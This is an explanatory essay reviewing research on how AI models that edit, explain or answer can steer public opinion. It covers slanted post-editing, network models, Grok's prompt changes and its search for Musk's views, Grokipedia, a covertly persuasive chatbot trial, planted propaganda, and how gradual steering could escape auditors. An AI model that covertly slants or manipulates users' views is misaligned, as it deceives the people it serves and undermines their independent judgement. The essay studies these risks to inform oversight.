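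*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how one model's slant could shift opinion across a network. It examines AI that sits between people, such as a tool that polishes a post before anyone else reads it. LinkedIn offered such a tool for more than two years before dropping it in 2026. X's "Explain this post" button, which has Grok add context to someone else's post, also sits between writer and reader.

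### Editing changes what a post argues

The researchers gave nine language models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn these into polished social media posts while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored how strongly each text supported or opposed its topic.

All of the models introduced some slant, and models from different developers mostly leaned the same way. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts on six topics, it made them more favourable to five, including abortion and feminism, and less favourable to atheism. It turned 61% of the anti-feminist posts into ones the software classed as feminist, and did the reverse less than 1% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and about 1%. Another model turned a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged as a climate change hoax, into a sincere call for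 action.

Few users would publish an edit that contradicted them, so Tsirtsis and colleagues left these reversals out of their main results. The scoring software also misjudged about 13% of the human-written posts in that set, which makes the exact size of the slant uncertain.

### A small pull, repeated

To work out what such edits might do to a whole population, the researchers adapted a model that the sociologists Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people keep revising their opinions, but never entirely let go of the view they started with. At each step, person *i*'s new opinion is

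*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = λ*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *x*ᵢ(0) is person *i*'s starting opinion, *y*ⱼ(*t*) is the opinion that contact *j* seems to hold, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the share of person *i*'s attention given to *j*. The number λ measures stubbornness, the weight people give their starting opinion. It can vary from person to person, but a single value keeps the arithmetic simple.

Without AI, people see their contacts' real opinions. The AI changes each opinion *x* on its way to the reader into

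*y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν,

where ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion that it passes on unchanged. It pulls everything else towards that point. If *m* is 0.9, each message moves a tenth of the way there.

Opinions then settle down, whatever the shape of the network. If everyone is equally stubborn and has the same total influence on others, the average opinion ends up at

[λ*x̄*(0) + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)ν] / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)],

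where *x̄*(0) is the average starting opinion. This is a weighted average of where people started and where the AI pulls them. Contacts' opinions have dropped out of the formula because they too come from those two sources.

Suppose three friends rate a proposal at 20, 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour). In each round, each friend forms a new opinion by giving 20% of the weight to their starting opinion and 40% to the message from each of the other two. The AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 80. The average message starts at 40, so the AI initially moves it by 4 points. The friends' average opinion is 43.2 after one round and 45.5 after two, and it passes 50 in the seventh. It settles at 51.4, a rise of 11.4 points, so a group that leaned against the proposal now leans slightly in favour.

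The size of the shift depends heavily on how stubborn people are and how many of their messages pass through the AI. The table shows how far the friends' average opinion moves under different assumptions.

| Weight on starting opinion (λ) | AI alters every message | AI alters 1% of messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.9 points | 0.36 points |
| 20% | 11.4 points | 0.16 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points | 0.04 points |
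| 80% | 1.0 point | 0.01 points |

The final shift exceeds the AI's initial pull only when *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ. That can't happen if people give at least half the weight to their starting opinions. The pull also has to continue for the final shift to exceed it. If the AI raised everyone's starting opinion by 4 points and then stopped, the average would settle exactly 4 points higher, however much people talked to one another.

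A large multiplier can also be misleading, because weaker pulls have larger multipliers. If the AI in the example moved each message a hundredth of the way instead of a tenth, the network would multiply the pull by 3.8 instead of 2.9, but the final shift would be only 1.5 points.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users and 1.8 million follower links. They measured how Gemma altered posts on each topic and applied those changes to the posts of a random group of users. In the abortion simulations, the average opinion moved further in favour as more people used the AI. When 60% of users did, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial pull. The shift was largest when people were not very stubborn, the population was almost evenly split, and the AI favoured the smaller side.

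The network was real, but the researchers assigned the opinions and the levels of stubbornness. The simulated users sent every post on the topic through the AI, and nothing outside the network changed anyone's mind. The figure of 8.9 is therefore what the model can produce under favourable settings, not an estimate of what has happened on any platform.

### One instruction in "Explain this post"

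To audit X's feature, the researchers used the instructions X had published for it. They asked Grok to explain 78 old posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life, five times each. Each explanation had three bullet points, which made 1,170 claims in all. An OpenAI model classified each claim by which side, if any, it supported.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it. A statistical model that accounted for repeated claims about the same post estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of 9 to 38.

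The researchers then removed X's four content guidelines one at a time. Most of the gap came from one guideline, "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective". ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold an unpopular view.) Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points. Without it, Grok showed no statistically significant lean.

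This is good evidence that the instruction caused the slant, because the posts were the same with and without it. It is weaker evidence about the feature as a whole, because the posts dated from 2016 and covered one subject, and the researchers queried Grok through its developer interface. They also measured which side a claim helped, not whether it was true. The instruction doesn't mention abortion, so the result doesn't show that anyone at X meant to favour one side. A general instruction about tone can apparently tilt answers on a subject its author may not have had in mind.

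### Slower loops through training and search

In the network model the AI never changes, but real developers keep training new models, partly on text that older models wrote. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) describes an experiment by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which each generation of a small model learned from text that the previous one had produced. Rare material disappeared first, and by the ninth generation the model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits. Developers can limit the damage, at least under some conditions, by keeping enough human writing in the training data.

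Search can create a faster loop, because a model may retrieve a page that repeats its own earlier answer. *RAG Collapse*, a 2026 study of models that retrieve their own writing, points out that human authors can feed this loop too, for example by asking ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writing an article around its list. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Writers who all rely on Google's top results cause a similar problem, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

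Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, ask when a model that both learns from people's beliefs and shapes them does more good than harm. In their theory, each person starts with one independent clue about an unknown number, then averages their belief with their neighbours' beliefs and the output of an AI trained on everyone's beliefs. The benchmark is the average of all the original clues.

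If the AI updates slowly, its developer can weight each group's beliefs so that people end up closer to the benchmark in a wide range of networks. If it updates too fast, it mostly absorbs beliefs it has just influenced, and no weighting works reliably across those networks. Fast updating can still help in a particular network, but the developer would need to know a lot about who listens to whom.

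The same theory favours several specialised sources over one general one. Local sources that learn from people who know a subject improve learning in every case Acemoglu and colleagues consider, and replacing them with a single global AI makes learning worse on at least one subject. This supports keeping local newspapers and specialist sites alongside a default AI model. But the theory assumes that no new evidence arrives after the start. In practice, reporters, courts and laboratories keep producing evidence, which could correct a shared mistake that would persist under that assumption.

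### What happens if people stop looking elsewhere

The supply of new evidence may shrink if people rely on AI instead of doing or funding research and reporting. A separate 2026 model by Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar explores this possibility. People who work out an answer for themselves often leave something others can use, such as a forum post or a corrected article, and AI may replace that work without adding to shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real but argues that the outcome depends on how far people cut back their own effort, which Acemoglu and his colleagues did not measure. It also disputes their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. That assumption looks increasingly hard to defend now that AI systems are proving major mathematical theorems, though proving theorems is different from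 gathering facts about local events such as council meetings.

Peterson defines "knowledge collapse" as a narrowing of what people know and of what they think is worth finding out. He represents everything there is to know as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to pay full price for a random sample from the whole curve, buy a cheaper AI sample or do nothing. The AI's samples are accurate but come only from the middle. Public knowledge is a curve estimated from the latest 100 samples, and people earn more when their sample brings that estimate closer to the true curve.

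Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the gap is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are half price. A modest saving for each person can therefore make public knowledge much narrower.

The result depends on strong assumptions. In the default version, the AI leaves out everything more than three-quarters of a standard deviation from the middle, which is over 40% of the curve. If it leaves out only what is beyond two standard deviations, roughly the rarest 5%, the effect is minimal. The result also requires each new generation to mistake what the public currently knows for everything there is to know. Without that mistake, the tails become thinner but the loss doesn't keep growing. People can also protect themselves by quickly noticing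 that rare knowledge has become more valuable and paying for it.

Current models don't fit the default version well. Wright and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers were only somewhat less varied than Google's search results. But they pooled many answers on each topic, and that variety is only useful to someone who sees more than one answer.

Simulations by Collins and colleagues give another reason to think the narrowing is avoidable. They start from Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but it needn't make a population better off on average, because copied knowledge goes out of date as fewer people check it. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), adding an AI that tracks the population's average belief leaves the paradox in place. The paradox disappears if people can tell that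 a copied answer has failed and then learn for themselves. People will soon notice if an AI-recommended repair doesn't stop a leak, but they may never get such a signal that their view of abortion law is slanted.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slant directly in a field experiment. They built a chatbot with web search and other standard features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot,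 and one of them finished with a single conversation with an AI that openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden slant changed support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by about 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error. The one open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a broader measure combining three questions, the hidden slant had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

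The effect was weak partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations. In ordinary use, a chatbot may have even fewer chances to bring up a given subject, because the researchers chose one that touches on jobs and money and paid people to keep chatting.

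Even among people who received the message because of the experiment, its estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many slanted messages as those whose chats offered the fewest, but did not change their minds more. The slanted passages had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open argument.

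Some users noticed the slant. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the normal one and were less willing to recommend it, but used it just as much during the trial. A company that slanted its chatbot more strongly might persuade more people, but it would also risk losing users and giving outside auditors more evidence of the slant.

AI can be powerfully persuasive when it argues openly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems beat professional canvassers and champion debaters at changing people's minds, mainly because they could produce more information more quickly. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly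 weakened its case for the conspiracy, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. But people in these experiments had agreed to a conversation about the subject. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

### Did the models' errors reach human forecasters?

Spiro looked for influence in a real community, the forecasting site Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and checked whether the community's forecasts moved towards those of the three models whose errors he had compared. They moved slightly towards the models, but they also moved towards the actual outcomes, as forecasts should when new information arrives. After he allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was too small to distinguish from chance.

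The test could easily have missed a real effect. By Spiro's own calculation, it had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated, and a reliable test would have needed about 500 questions. Metaculus users also had little reason to copy the models, because they were much better forecasters, with an average squared error of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best model. An even bigger problem is that he compared the models' predictions with the first forecast recorded after 1 February 2023, when people had had ChatGPT for only a few months and the models he tested didn't yet exist.

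He also found that before ChatGPT, the forecasters tended to be overconfident about the same kinds of question as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Five subjects are too few to read much into the change, but the earlier similarity suggests that the models picked up mistakes from human writing. If so, a default answerer may confirm existing slants more than it introduces new ones, and people who share a model's bias are the least likely to notice it.

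### Which parts of the network model hold up

The basic income trial casts most doubt on the assumption of a constant pull. In the network model, the AI alters all of its users' messages on a topic, while the trial's chatbot had an opportunity to introduce its slant in about one conversation in 30. The table's column for 1% of messages is therefore probably closer to ordinary chatbot use than the column for all messages. The trial also suggests that people don't fully absorb each slanted message, and that some become suspicious of the source.

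These doubts apply less to features built into political discussion. A user who presses "Explain this post" under a post about abortion, or asks for a fact-check, has already chosen the subject, so the AI doesn't need to introduce it. Readers can more easily discount an answer labelled as Grok's than a friend's AI-polished post, because they may not know that a model changed the post.

The trial also can't show how much people influence one another's opinions, because it assigned the slanted chatbot to individuals, whose friends were mostly not using it. The slant moved the average user by a little over 1 point on a 100-point scale. The Friedkin-Johnsen model implies that the same steady push on everyone would eventually move the average by about 6 points if people give 20% of the weight to their starting opinions, and by about 2.5 points if they give 50%. Nobody knows which figure is closer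 for users of X, and the trial's weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up over time.

Eight weeks is also too short to test the loops through training data, search results and the funding of journalism. Measuring the spread between people would be easier. A platform could give different versions of an AI feature to separate clusters of users who mostly talk to each other, then survey both the people who use it and their friends who don't. If the friends' opinions shifted too, researchers would have their first direct estimate of the multiplier.

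## Who can change the model's answers, and who has?

The owner of a platform's default model can change its answers most directly, by rewriting its instructions or retraining it. Governments can pass laws about what the model may say, and outsiders can publish false stories for it to find. The best-documented cases involve Grok, partly because its replies on X are public and many users enjoy testing it.

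### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, the week xAI released Grok 3, users asked it who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. Its reasoning included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", as Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Musk controlled both X and xAI. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said that an employee had made the change thinking it would help, that Musk wasn't involved, and that the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The instruction seems to have lasted a few days at most.

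The same answer later changed again, with much less attention. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), Grok had been naming Musk and Trump, but by 13 April it replied that the biggest spreader of misinformation was hard to identify, however the reporter phrased the question. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign that xAI had changed the model on purpose. That is plausible, but further training or different search results could have had the same effect. The new answer is defensible, since it is hard to measure who spreads the most misinformation. Without a leaked instruction, users could not tell whether xAI had corrected an overconfident answer or protected its owner.

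In May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, an unfounded claim that Musk and Trump were promoting at the time. Users noticed immediately because the replies had nothing to do with their questions. On 15 May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts on GitHub. It didn't disclose who had changed the prompt or exactly what they had changed, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*.

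If xAI's explanations are true, individual employees twice changed Grok's answers for everyone on X, so capture may not require the owner's approval.

### July 2025

In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". Around 6 July, xAI officially made the next change, adding instructions to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if the evidence supported them.

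Users soon reported that Grok had shifted to the right. One said it had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI took it offline for a while and removed the "politically incorrect" instruction. Musk blamed users, saying Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". Users did provoke some of the worst posts, but they had been provoking Grok for months, and these posts came within days of the new instructions. On 15 July, xAI restored a prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers.

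Grok 4, which replaced the older model on 9 July, had a different problem. In *Grok* (2025), Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and its search log showed that it looked up Musk's posts on the subject before answering. The system prompt contained no instruction to do this. Willison thought it most likely happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. The company gave a similar explanation. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that by 15 July xAI had added a line requiring answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and was also working on the underlying model.

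Publishing the prompt could not have exposed this behaviour, because the prompt didn't cause it. Users found it only because xAI let them see the model's searches.

### What the New York Times test measured

The New York Times tested how much the prompt changes had altered Grok's politics. Its reporters used the developer interface to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under system prompts from different dates (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*).

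By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage FlowingData quotes from the article. Musk was complaining at the time that Grok was too "woke", so the leftward shifts suggest that he had only rough control over it. A single average score for political slant would have understated how much the answers changed, because shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out.

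Some answers changed completely. With its May prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilisation switched overnight to low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

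The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses that doesn't receive these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Most of the slant on X therefore seems to have come from a few lines of text rather than from training. That makes the slant easy to add and to remove. Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes moved Grok back toward neutrality.

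### Opposite picks in the 2026 midterms

By 2026, Musk and xAI were promoting Grok 4.20 as less "politically correct" than its rivals, as Miller reports in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (2026). But in a Washington Post test that Digital Trends describes in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions*, Grok still presented left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones, though it leaned further right than the other chatbots.

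A test before the midterm elections gave a much more lopsided result. On 21 October, Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. It asked about each race three times with web search on, and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. When they named a major-party candidate, Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time.

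Those percentages leave out refusals, which were common. With refusals included, Grok recommended a Republican in 66% of its answers and GPT recommended a Democrat in 75%, based on the counts in 林's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026). Neither model was simply predicting the local winner. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races in heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 races in heavily Republican ones.

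Search probably explains much of Grok's result. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39% of its answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because this version changed both things at once, it can't separate their effects. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access Grok declined to choose in 27 cases out of 30.

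The test doesn't show that either company wanted these answers. The ordinary ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that the developer interface doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. A year earlier, the conservative site PJ Media reported in *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) that Grok was advising users to vote for every Democrat on a Virginia ballot. Its evidence was a few screenshots, but a model can lean in different directions depending on its version, the wording of the question and the pages it finds. Begeek also reports that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some requests to Grok. Outsiders who read only xAI's published prompts may miss part of what shapes Grok's answers.

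### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk presented it as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he has called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Other companies' models cite it. A March 2026 analysis found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode (DiResta and Robertson, 2026, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*). That is about 1.4% of Wikipedia's 25 million, but errors or slant in Grokipedia can still reach people who never use Grok.

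Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles, almost the whole site, within days of its launch. Just over half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. The others differed more from Wikipedia's versions, and 11.7% of them cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia naturally does better by its own editors' standard, but it also did better, by a smaller margin, on independent ratings of websites. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's.

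Poor sources can lead to false claims about people. DiResta writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia's original entry on her wrongly claimed that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

The largest international comparison of political slant is *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* by Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026). They had four AI models rate the neutrality of articles about 1,394 members of governments around the world. The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia favoured socially liberal ones. The models disagreed widely, with Claude rating only 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, so the percentages mean little on their own. But all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as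 more biased than Wikipedia.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, looked for signs that the encyclopedia favours Musk's political allies. Software estimated how conservative or liberal the author of each sentence seemed in biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For the 1,022 with voting records in Congress, the difference between the two encyclopedias roughly followed the line

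shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × ideology,

where ideology runs from about −1 for the most liberal voting record to 1 for the most conservative. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia moves the biography of a Republican at 0.5 to the right by 0.18 and that of a Democrat at −0.5 to the left by 0.05. It doesn't move the biography of a politician at about −0.3 at all.

Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians, with an overall tilt to the right. Koch and Posztos suggest the model may be writing about each politician in the voice of their supporters. They found no sign of extra help for Musk's allies. Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political committee had spent at least $100,000 moved right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 in similar races without its money. That difference is well within the margin of error. The software can't distinguish a biography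 that endorses conservative positions from one that describes them, so part of the shift may not be slant.

xAI has also made large changes to Grokipedia without announcing them. DiResta and Robertson found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March 2026, after which the public log listed many accepted corrections as rejected. From about 24 April, the articles stopped changing altogether. In June, readers asked for the SpaceX entry to mention the company's share offering, but their requests were still waiting for review weeks later. Some regular contributors complained online that the queue had stalled. DiResta and Robertson published their findings on 5 August, more than three months after the freeze began.

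### Governments

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, tested seven leading Chinese chatbots in 2026. In 53% of cases, they failed to debunk false claims that favoured China, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots (Lin and Blachez, 2026, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*). The gap arose mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A refusal leaves users uninformed, but they can see that something is missing. The models behind these chatbots are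 becoming popular in the West, although other companies that run them may not apply the same filters.

The United States has used its buying power to influence models' answers. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them. Developers can meet part of this requirement by disclosing system prompts and other documents, which could help reveal how an owner has steered a model's answers.

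The order doesn't cover the models that companies offer to the public, so it is much weaker than China's rules. But developers may not want to maintain a separate model for the government, so the government's idea of neutrality could affect the answers everyone gets. It matters who decides what counts as neutral, because an official who thinks an accurate answer is ideological could pressure a developer to change it.

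Governments can also influence models by controlling what their own media publish, without giving developers any orders. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked models about China's government and leaders in Chinese and in English. The answers in Chinese were more positive, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. An American company's model can pick up this slant from its training text without the company intending it. Testing the model only in English won't reveal the slant, because it differs between languages.

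### Stories written for models to find

A Moscow-based network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard concluded that the network's main aim was to influence chatbots rather than to persuade readers directly.

NewsGuard's early tests suggested that such methods worked well. In 2024, leading chatbots repeated false stories from a network of fake local news sites in about a third of their responses, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI chatbots spread Russian propaganda*. A broader audit of controversial news topics found that chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*.

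That apparent doubling is partly a result of how NewsGuard counted. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in 2024 but answered all of them in 2025. Among the questions they answered, the share of false responses rose from about 26% to 35%, so roughly half of the increase came from the chatbots no longer declining to answer. The change also varied by company. The French company Mistral's chatbot stayed at 37% in both years, according to Euronews (2025).

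In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested newer systems with 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December. They asked two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

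The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time on average. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story. The comparison with search engines is the fairer one for people who would otherwise have searched the web. NPR also found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results did.

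The AI summaries above search results debunked most of the stories, but they did so less often than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, while Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed answers still gave useful context and links. The objection is fair, and with only 15 stories, small differences between products mean little. But the summaries are the closest of these products to a default, and Google's users can't turn them off.

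The 2025 and 2026 tests used different stories and questions, so they don't show exactly how much chatbots have improved. Still, NPR's result and the 24% failure rate that Lin and Blachez found for Western chatbots suggest that flooding the web is less effective than the earlier figures implied.

Planting false stories probably still works on subjects that few reliable outlets cover. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. NewsGuard asked DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot in Mandarin about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. It reported that DeepSeek cited a Russian state outlet to support a false claim about the number of signatures, and that Copilot cited an English-language site from a network of fake news sites. A planted story like this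 can keep misleading models until a reliable source contradicts it or a developer blocks the site.

### Do readers resist a slanted checker?

Steering would matter less if readers discounted a fact-checker whose politics they could recognise. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested this with 705 Americans, using two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched only left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning views, and the other was its right-leaning equivalent.

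Participants first rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each chatbot for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it throughout. The table shows the average change in trust.

| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
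|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Most participants recognised the chatbots' politics but followed their verdicts anyway. A chatbot's perceived politics mattered mainly when it confirmed a true headline far from the participant's own views. Trust then rose less if the chatbot also seemed far from those views. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics made no significant difference.

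People therefore benefited from accurate checks even from a politically opposed source, but they also followed wrong verdicts. When a chatbot wrongly rejected a true headline, trust fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot was right. Participants resisted more when a chatbot wrongly confirmed a false headline.

These experiments didn't test capture directly. He and colleagues told both chatbots to cite professional fact-checkers where possible, and the chatbots were right about 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the chatbot and the type of headline. Their errors were accidental, perhaps on headlines that people were already unsure about. The chatbots also had no famous owner. In the earlier survey experiment by Renault and his colleagues, reactions split along party lines when people learned that a verdict came from Grok. A well-known owner may make readers more cautious than a visible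 political slant does.

When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. If people are offered several slanted checkers, many may therefore pick the one that agrees with them.

### Would anyone notice?

Grok's history gives some reason to think that crude steering fails quickly. Within days, users exposed the instruction protecting Musk and Trump, the South Africa replies and the effects of the July prompt, and xAI reversed or revised each change. But these are the cases people noticed, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed. They were also unusually easy to spot, because Grok displayed its instructions in the first case, changed the subject in the second and praised Hitler in the third.

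A small slant is much harder to see. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 Americans who put the same questions to their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, twice with its memory of past chats on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT almost never told anyone how to vote, and the researchers found no substantial difference in its tone or sources. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. These results are preliminary and concern personalisation rather than capture, but an owner could slant answers in the same way, and individual users would be unlikely to notice.

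Gradual steering could escape attention because small shifts take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a tester needs about 1,600 independent answers from each version of a model. For a shift of one full standard deviation, about 16 are enough. If an owner makes ten changes of 0.1 in the same direction, a tester who compares each version only with the one before will probably miss every change unless they collect thousands of answers, but a tester who kept a few dozen answers from the first version can easily see the total shift. Gradual steering is therefore hard to notice mainly when nobody has kept the old answers and nobody can recreate them in the way the Times did with Grok's old prompts.

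An owner who keeps the slant small also loses most of the influence it could have on each reader. In the basic income trial, eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by only about one point. I think a strong slant on a few subjects is more dangerous than a slight slant on everything. An owner could make a model give relevant, reasonable-sounding but misleading answers about one company, one lawsuit or one local election. A general test such as the Times's 41 questions might not cover any of those subjects, and the experiments by He and colleagues suggest that many readers would believe the answers.

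Grok's users on X could also compare public replies, read published prompts and, for a time, watch the model search. Other people may not have these advantages. Someone who asks Meta AI a question on WhatsApp has nothing to compare the answer with, so they may not notice if it has changed.

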